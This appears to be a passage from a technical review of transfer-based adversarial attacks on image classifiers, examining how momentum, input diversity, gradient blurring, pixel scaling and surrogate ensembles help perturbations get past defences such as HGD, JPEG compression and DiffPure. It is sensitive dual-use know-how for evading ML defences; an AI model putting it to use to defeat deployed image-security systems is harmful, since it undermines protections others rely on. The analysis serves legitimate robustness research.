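| HGD | 6.9 | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| Random resizing and padding | 8.7 | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| JPEG compression | 20.3 | 30.7 | 28.2 |

DI is far better than TI against Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, but far worse against most of the defences. Against HGD, TI raises the success rate from 6.9% to 25.7%, while DI adds less than three percentage points.

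### Does shift invariance justify the blur?

Dong and colleagues base the shortcut on translation invariance, the idea that a convolutional network recognises an object wherever it is in the image. To check this, they shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels each way and found that the loss on four networks changed smoothly and only slightly.

Invariance of the loss does not lead to a blurred gradient. If shifting an image never changed the loss, every term J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) in the objective would equal J(x, y), and so would their weighted sum. The gradient would then be the plain gradient, making TI the same attack as I-FGSM. In the exact formula, the gradient would move with the object, and shifting it back would cancel the movement.

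The shortcut requires a different assumption, that the gradient stays at the same pixel positions when the object moves. This holds exactly for a linear model, where each pixel's weight doesn't depend on the image, but such a model is generally not shift-invariant. If both assumptions held exactly, the gradient would be the same at every pixel (apart from the borders), and blurring it would change nothing. The measured loss therefore doesn't support the step that Dong and colleagues use it to justify. Testing the gradients themselves or comparing the shortcut with the full 225-gradient attack would have been more relevant, but the paper reports neither.

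The explanation based on attention maps also has a problem of scale. A 15×15 kernel corresponds to shifts of at most seven pixels, or about 2% of the image's width. Shifts that small can hardly compensate for a defended model that relies on a different part of the object.

### Low frequencies as a rival explanation

The frequency of a perturbation is how quickly it varies across the image. Fine speckle has a high frequency, and broad patches have a low one. Blurring the gradient averages out the speckle. The sign step then restores each change to full size, but neighbouring pixels now tend to move in the same direction, which makes the perturbation patchy. The rival explanation is that TI works because it produces patches, which defences remove or resist less well than speckle.

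Gaussian blurring of the gradient had worked before anyone linked it to translation. Sharma, Le and Alzantot used it to regularise the gradient in the targeted attack that won their 2018 contest. In a ten-step attack, blurring raised the targeted success rate on HGD from zero to 62.9% and barely lowered it on the surrogates. They described its effectiveness as poorly understood.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) then tested frequency directly in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They restricted MI-FGSM's perturbations to chosen frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. In one setting they kept only the lowest 128×128 of the 299×299 components, about 18%. They also tried keeping the same number of components from the highest frequencies, from a middle band and at random. Only the low-frequency version consistently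 improved transfer, which suggests that a smaller search space is not enough by itself.

Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies helped a great deal against defended networks. Adding HGD's denoiser to an adversarially trained network gave no extra protection against these perturbations. The restriction did not improve transfer between undefended networks, however. Blurring the perturbation with a Gaussian filter gave the same pattern of results, and the argument for blurring did not involve shifted images. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mainly removes weaknesses outside the low frequencies, while undefended networks also share weaknesses at other frequencies.

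*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) separates blurring even further from the translation argument by applying it to finished perturbations from a trained generator network. The blurring made them stronger against adversarially trained networks and weaker against ordinary ones. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) proposed that defences that clean the image by denoising leave low frequencies largely unchanged. Its low-frequency attack used up to 30,000 queries to the victim and consistently got past JPEG compression and a defence that reduces the number of colour levels.

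These experiments give the low-frequency explanation much better support than the translation argument has. The low-frequency explanation also accounts for TI's small gains on the Inception networks and large gains on HGD in the table. Two results fit this explanation less well. JPEG compression discards fine detail, yet TI gained only 7.9 points there, the least among the defences. TI also added 13 points on VGG-16, which has no defence. VGG-16 normally takes 224×224-pixel images, so shrinking the image may have removed speckle much as a defence would, but Dong and colleagues did not examine this.

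The attention maps may still reflect a real difference between defended and ordinary models. Dong and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of defended models follow shapes a person would recognise, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Blurring the gradient of an ordinary surrogate may simply bring it closer to the gradient of a defended victim.

Adding TI, which blurs the gradient, also changes how best to use DI. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, enlarged DI's frame well beyond 330 pixels and then shrank the result back to 299. Larger frames reduced success on unseen models without TI, but with TI success rose until the frame reached about 520 pixels. They attribute this to stripes of zeros that the resizing leaves in the gradient, which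 survive the blur and preserve some detail. They did not test the stripes separately from the resizing, so this explanation is less certain than the trends themselves.

### Dividing the pixel values

SI, which Lin and colleagues introduced alongside NI-FGSM, scales the pixel values and leaves the image's size alone. At each step it averages the gradients from m copies, each with half the pixel values of the one before:

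$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \nabla_x J(x/2^i, y)$$

With the usual m of 5, the copies are made by multiplying the original pixel values by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The copies get darker if the values run from 0 to 255, but fade towards grey if the program has first converted them to the range from −1 to 1, as is common for Inception networks.

Lin and colleagues call this "model augmentation", because each scaling step placed in front of the surrogate acts as another model. The scaling has to roughly preserve the loss, so that the new model still classifies images well. They plotted the loss at different scales and found it stable between 0.1 and 1.3 times the original values.

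The objection to TI's derivation also applies to SI. If scaling never changed the loss, J(x/2ⁱ, y) would equal J(x, y) for every image, so all five copies would have the same gradient with respect to x. SI would then take five times the computation of the basic attack for the same result. SI's gradients differ only because the invariance is imperfect. Two models can assign nearly the same loss to a photograph and still have quite different gradients there, which a plot of the loss cannot show. One of SI's copies, scaled by 1/16 (about 0.06), also falls outside the stable range.

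DI would also do nothing if resizing and padding had no effect on the loss. A useful transformation must change the gradient while keeping the object recognisable to the surrogate, and loss curves test only whether the object stays recognisable.

SI improves transfer to defended victims. Zou and colleagues combined it with TI and momentum, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Their results can be compared with those Dong and colleagues obtained without SI, because the two papers used the same settings and agree to within 1.5 points on an attack that both ran.

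| Defended victim | TI and momentum (%) | With SI added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 (three-model version) | 35.8 | 48.4 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 (four-model version) | 35.1 | 51.2 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 25.8 | 37.5 |
| HGD | 25.7 | 36.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 23.9 | 34.6 |
| NIPS-r3 | 26.7 | 40.0 |

The gains range from 10.6 to 16.1 points. These figures assume that the attack Zou and colleagues label SI-TIM does not include DI. Their list of abbreviations includes DI in it, but they report Nesterov versions with and without DI separately, under names that reflect the difference. SI also computes five gradients per step where TI computes one, and neither paper gives the attack without SI the same amount of computation. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging more gradients, as VMI-FGSM does with random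 neighbours, rather than from scaling.

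## How well do the attacks work against defended and newer models?

When Inception-v3 was the only surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 less than 10% of the time. Adding DI and TI raised this to 37.4% in the 2019 experiments by Dong and colleagues. Several papers report much higher rates, from 73% to 93.5%, but those come from attacks on several surrogates at once.

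### Fusing several surrogates

An ensemble attack looks for a single image that fools all its surrogates, on the reasoning that such an image probably exploits a weakness that other networks share. The attacker has to combine the surrogates' outputs somewhere. A network first computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. The loss comes from those probabilities. In their 2017 paper on momentum, Dong and colleagues tried averaging the losses, the probabilities and the logits. With K surrogates, the fused-logit version is:

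$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad J(x, y) = -\log\big(\mathrm{softmax}(l(x))_y\big)$$

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and are usually equal.

Adversarial images were crafted against three undefended networks at a time and tested on a fourth. Fusing the three networks' logits gave the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons, across four held-out networks and three attacks. With MI-FGSM as the attack and Inception-v3 held out, the success rate was 87.9% with fused logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

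Dong and colleagues suggest that fusing logits works better than averaging losses because logits preserve more detail about each network's output. The derivatives may provide a more specific reason. When the attacker averages losses, each network's gradient includes a factor equal to 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a network that still gives the correct label 99%, and 0.9 for one that is down to 10%, so the attack gives the most weight to networks it has already fooled. With fused logits, the factor is the same for every network. This would explain the better results, although Dong and colleagues did not measure each network's contribution.

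Using several surrogates together greatly improves transfer. In the same paper, MI-FGSM succeeded 69.8% of the time on Inception-v3 with the best single surrogate, 18 points less than with all three together. Dong and colleagues also held out each ensemble adversarially trained model in turn and ran MI-FGSM for 20 steps on the other six networks. The resulting examples fooled the held-out model 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% to 26.1% for the best single undefended surrogate. However, two of the six networks had been trained much like the held-out model.

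### What won the NIPS 2017 contests?

MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017. The organisers set epsilon between 4 and 16 and ran every attack against every submitted defence. For the untargeted contest, Dong and colleagues fused eight networks: four undefended models, three ensemble adversarially trained models, and an Inception-v3 with standard adversarial training, which had a quarter of the weight of each of the others. Their targeted entry used two networks when epsilon was below 8 and five when it was larger.

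Xie and colleagues later recreated part of the untargeted contest. They used the same eight surrogates and tested the adversarial images on the top three defences and three of the organisers' baseline networks. They chose epsilon at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch.

| Target | Among the surrogates? | I-FGSM (%) | MI-FGSM (%) | DI (%) | DI with momentum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD (first place) | No | 14.0 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
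| Random resizing and padding (second) | No | 35.6 | 45.7 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| NIPS-r3 (third) | No | 30.9 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 64.4 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Yes | 98.2 | 97.3 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 96.4 | 95.4 | 90.7 | 92.4 |
| Inception-v3 | Yes | 99.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Average of all six | | 62.4 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| Average of the three unseen defences | | 26.8 | 35.7 | 43.0 | 51.4 |

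Xie and colleagues present the 73.0% average success rate, 6.6 points above the winning attack, as evidence of superior transferability. But three of the six targets were white-box, since the attacker had computed gradients on them. On the other three, DI with momentum averages 51.4%, so the 73.0% overstates how well the attack transfers. Including the white-box targets also understates how much DI helps, because DI slightly lowers success on the surrogates. On the unseen defences, it leads MI-FGSM by 15.7 points.

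Some of that lead comes from DI using the same transformation as the second-placed defence, against which it makes its largest gain. Without that defence, the lead falls to about 11 points. Against HGD, the contest's best defence, DI with momentum succeeded only 20% of the time, slightly less often than DI alone.

The table also helps to explain why MI-FGSM won. It fooled the top defence only about 15% of the time, but succeeded at least 95% of the time on the baselines it had attacked directly. Because each attack was tested against every submitted defence, it was useful to include networks that defenders were likely to submit or build on, and the eight-network ensemble included many of these. Momentum also raised I-FGSM's success rate on the three unseen defences by about nine percentage points.

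### Combining the attacks

Dong and colleagues ran a cleaner test in their 2019 paper, attacking eight defences with only the four undefended networks of the usual test bed as surrogates. Epsilon was always 16. The table averages their results on the assumption that their DI attacks include momentum, which the paper doesn't state outright.

| Attack on four fused surrogates | Average over eight defences (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
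|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.4 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 45.6 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| DI with momentum | 61.9 | 45.9 | 82.5 |
| TI with momentum | 72.8 | 68.3 | 77.2 |
| DI and TI with momentum | 82.0 | 78.0 | 84.8 |

TI helps most against defences where the other attacks are weakest. Adding it to DI raised success on HGD from 57.7% to 82.6%, but on JPEG compression only from 82.5% to 83.4%. Using an ensemble of surrogates matters about as much as using the transformations. With DI, TI and momentum combined, average success over the same defences was 41.1% with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and 60.6% with Inception-ResNet-v2, the best single surrogate.

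Lin and colleagues added SI and Nesterov look-ahead to DI and TI, and called the result SI-NI-TI-DIM. Its average success rate against the three ensemble adversarially trained models was 93.5%, compared with 79.6% for DI and TI without the additions. Against six other defences it averaged 90.3%, compared with 75.6% for DI and TI and 38.9% for MI-FGSM. Its lowest success rate among those six was 71.4%, against randomised smoothing.

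Wang and He then added variance tuning to all three transformations and tested nine defences. Using the same four surrogates as Lin and colleagues, they reached success rates of 88.9% with momentum (VMI-FGSM) and 90.1% with look-ahead as well. Variance tuning contributed 3.8 and 6.6 percentage points, respectively. The 85.1% that the paper's abstract reports as the improvement is actually the momentum version's success rate without variance tuning.

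Variance tuning helped much more when Inception-v3 was the only surrogate, raising the momentum version's success rate from 56.5% to 69.6%. Using several surrogates and sampling random neighbours both stop the attack from depending on one network's gradient at one point, so variance tuning helps less when the attacker already has several surrogates.

The same experiments suggest that look-ahead contributed little to SI-NI-TI-DIM. With all three transformations but no variance tuning, the average success rate against the nine defences was 83.5% with look-ahead and 85.1% with plain momentum.

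The size of a reported gain also depends on who runs the baseline. Wang and He's look-ahead baseline combines the same methods as SI-NI-TI-DIM. On the six defences common to both papers, Wang and He measured an average success rate of 85.7% for it, while Lin and colleagues had reported 90.3%. Variance tuning raises the average to 91.3%, which is 5.6 points above the rerun baseline but only one point above the published figure. Lin and colleagues list 16 steps and Wang and He list ten, which may explain some of the difference between the two baseline results.

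All of these defences date from 2020 or earlier. The results show that an attacker with a few public networks could get past most of them without sending any queries.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings in February 2026. For the attacks covered here, the surrogate was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They measured success on 13 models:

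- ResNet-50 itself
- three other undefended convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3)
- four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin)
- five defences: HGD, randomised smoothing, an adversarially trained network, a purifying network called NRP, and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

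The benchmark's DI, TI and SI attacks all include momentum. In the table below, the gradient counts follow from the attacks' definitions, and the averages for groups of models come from the benchmark's individual results.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Three other convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | HGD (%) | DiffPure (%) | All 13 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
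| MI-FGSM | 1 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 54.9 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
| DI | 1 | 64.8 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 19.9 | 49.6 |
| TI | 1 | 47.9 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| SI | 5 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 47.9 |

The update rules rank in the same order as in the original papers. Momentum does much better than I-FGSM, look-ahead adds a little, and variance tuning adds a lot. The averages in the last column somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer, because they include near-perfect scores on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Without it, MI-FGSM averages 33.1% and VMI-FGSM 48.8%.

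Attacks crafted on a convolutional surrogate fool transformers less often than they fool other convolutional networks. VMI-FGSM, DI and SI all improve on MI-FGSM more against transformers than against convolutional networks. ViT is the hardest to fool, with attack success rates of 14.5% for MI-FGSM and 31.9% for VMI-FGSM.

TI has the most uneven results. It raises MI-FGSM's success on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, the best result in the table, but lowers it on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. This fits the explanation that TI works by making the perturbation patchy, since DiffPure's noise should hide fine speckle more easily than broad patches. The results for PI-FGSM, another attack in the benchmark, support this. PI-FGSM doesn't use shifted images, but it spreads any change that would exceed epsilon over the surrounding pixels. Like TI, it does better than MI-FGSM on DiffPure, at 38.3%, and worse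 on Swin, at 20.6%.

Surprisingly, DI is far better than TI against the denoising defense HGD in the benchmark, whereas TI was far better in the 2019 experiments with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The choice of surrogate probably explains much of this difference. When the 2019 paper used a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate instead, the two attacks were nearly equal against HGD, with DI reaching 32.6% and TI 31.8%.

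Attacking an ensemble also raises success on the newer models. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, using momentum. Success on the four transformers averaged 54.4%, up from 22.8% with ResNet-50 alone, and success on HGD rose from 17.9% to 63.0%. Success on DiffPure was still only 20.6%. The ensemble's overall average in the benchmark is 66.8%, but this includes the four surrogates among the 13 models, the same problem as in the NIPS comparison. The average on the other nine is 52.2%.

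Newer single-surrogate attacks do much better than MI-FGSM and its early successors, which are now baselines. MEF (maximin expected flatness), a 2024 attack, averages 77.5% over the 13 models. OPS, a 2025 attack that combines several image transformations with random perturbations, averages 91.2% and reaches 88.9% on DiffPure.

Wang and colleagues did not combine attacks from different categories, so they give no updated figure for variance tuning with DI, TI and SI. They also describe attacks that use momentum and data augmentation against vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but give no success rates for these attacks.

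### Errors that are not the attacker's doing

The seven attacks in the table all score between 39.7% and 41.9% on the benchmark's adversarially trained network, but most of that is probably the network's ordinary error. Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled image, including any that the network would have got wrong without an attack, and their tables have no row for unaltered images. I-FGSM scores 39.7% on this network but only 5.9% on HGD, and even VMI-FGSM adds only 2.2 points to I-FGSM's score on this network.

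The benchmark's targeted attacks show the same pattern. Their success rates include few ordinary mistakes, which rarely produce the label the attacker chose. One of these attacks, Everywhere Attack, succeeded 56.3% of the time against HGD but only 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained network.

The network can still be attacked. OPS scores 60.9% on it, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate first, scores 70.8%. The differences between attacks are more informative here than the scores themselves, because the network's ordinary errors affect every score.

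### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Wang and colleagues note that several later attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, and take this as a sign that the designers of those attacks chose weak baselines. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the benchmark, ten have a lower average and another four beat it by two points or less. Xiaosen Wang is first author on both the benchmark and the paper that introduced VMI-FGSM. The attacks with the highest averages in their categories, MEF among gradient-based attacks and OPS among input-transformation attacks, come from other groups.

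The criticism is fair for only some of these attacks. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, while many of its rivals compute one or two. AI-FGTM, which changes the step size and replaces the sign with a smoother function, averages 36.3%, which is lower than MI-FGSM's average with the same number of gradients. IE-FGSM averages the gradient at the current image with one at an anticipated next image. It reaches 43.1%, nearly five points more than MI-FGSM, with one extra gradient per step. Comparing it with VMI-FGSM doesn't show much about whether that extra gradient is a good use of computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, but their own tables leave this out.

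Of the early methods, DI gives the largest improvement for the computation it needs. It adds 11.3 points to MI-FGSM's average without any extra gradients, whereas VMI-FGSM adds 14.4 points with 20 extra gradients per step and SI adds 9.6 with four. Combining methods can multiply the number of gradients. If VMI-FGSM also computes SI's five scaled copies for every neighbour, each step takes 105 gradients per surrogate, or 420 with four surrogates. This is still feasible for a single image, but it makes comparisons with a one-gradient attack hard to interpret.

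The surrogate's weights can also affect a comparison. The software library torchvision has released new weights for its ResNet models, trained with stronger data augmentation, so two papers that name the same ResNet may have used different weights. Wang and colleagues report that the networks with the new weights are more robust than the old versions, and they recommend using the new weights.

The benchmark includes one attack, DEM, that gives DI more computation. DEM, which Zou and colleagues introduced alongside their larger resizing frames, averages the gradients from several resized copies at each step. It reaches 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DI and 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. An attacker who can compute extra gradients would probably do better using resized copies than random neighbours.
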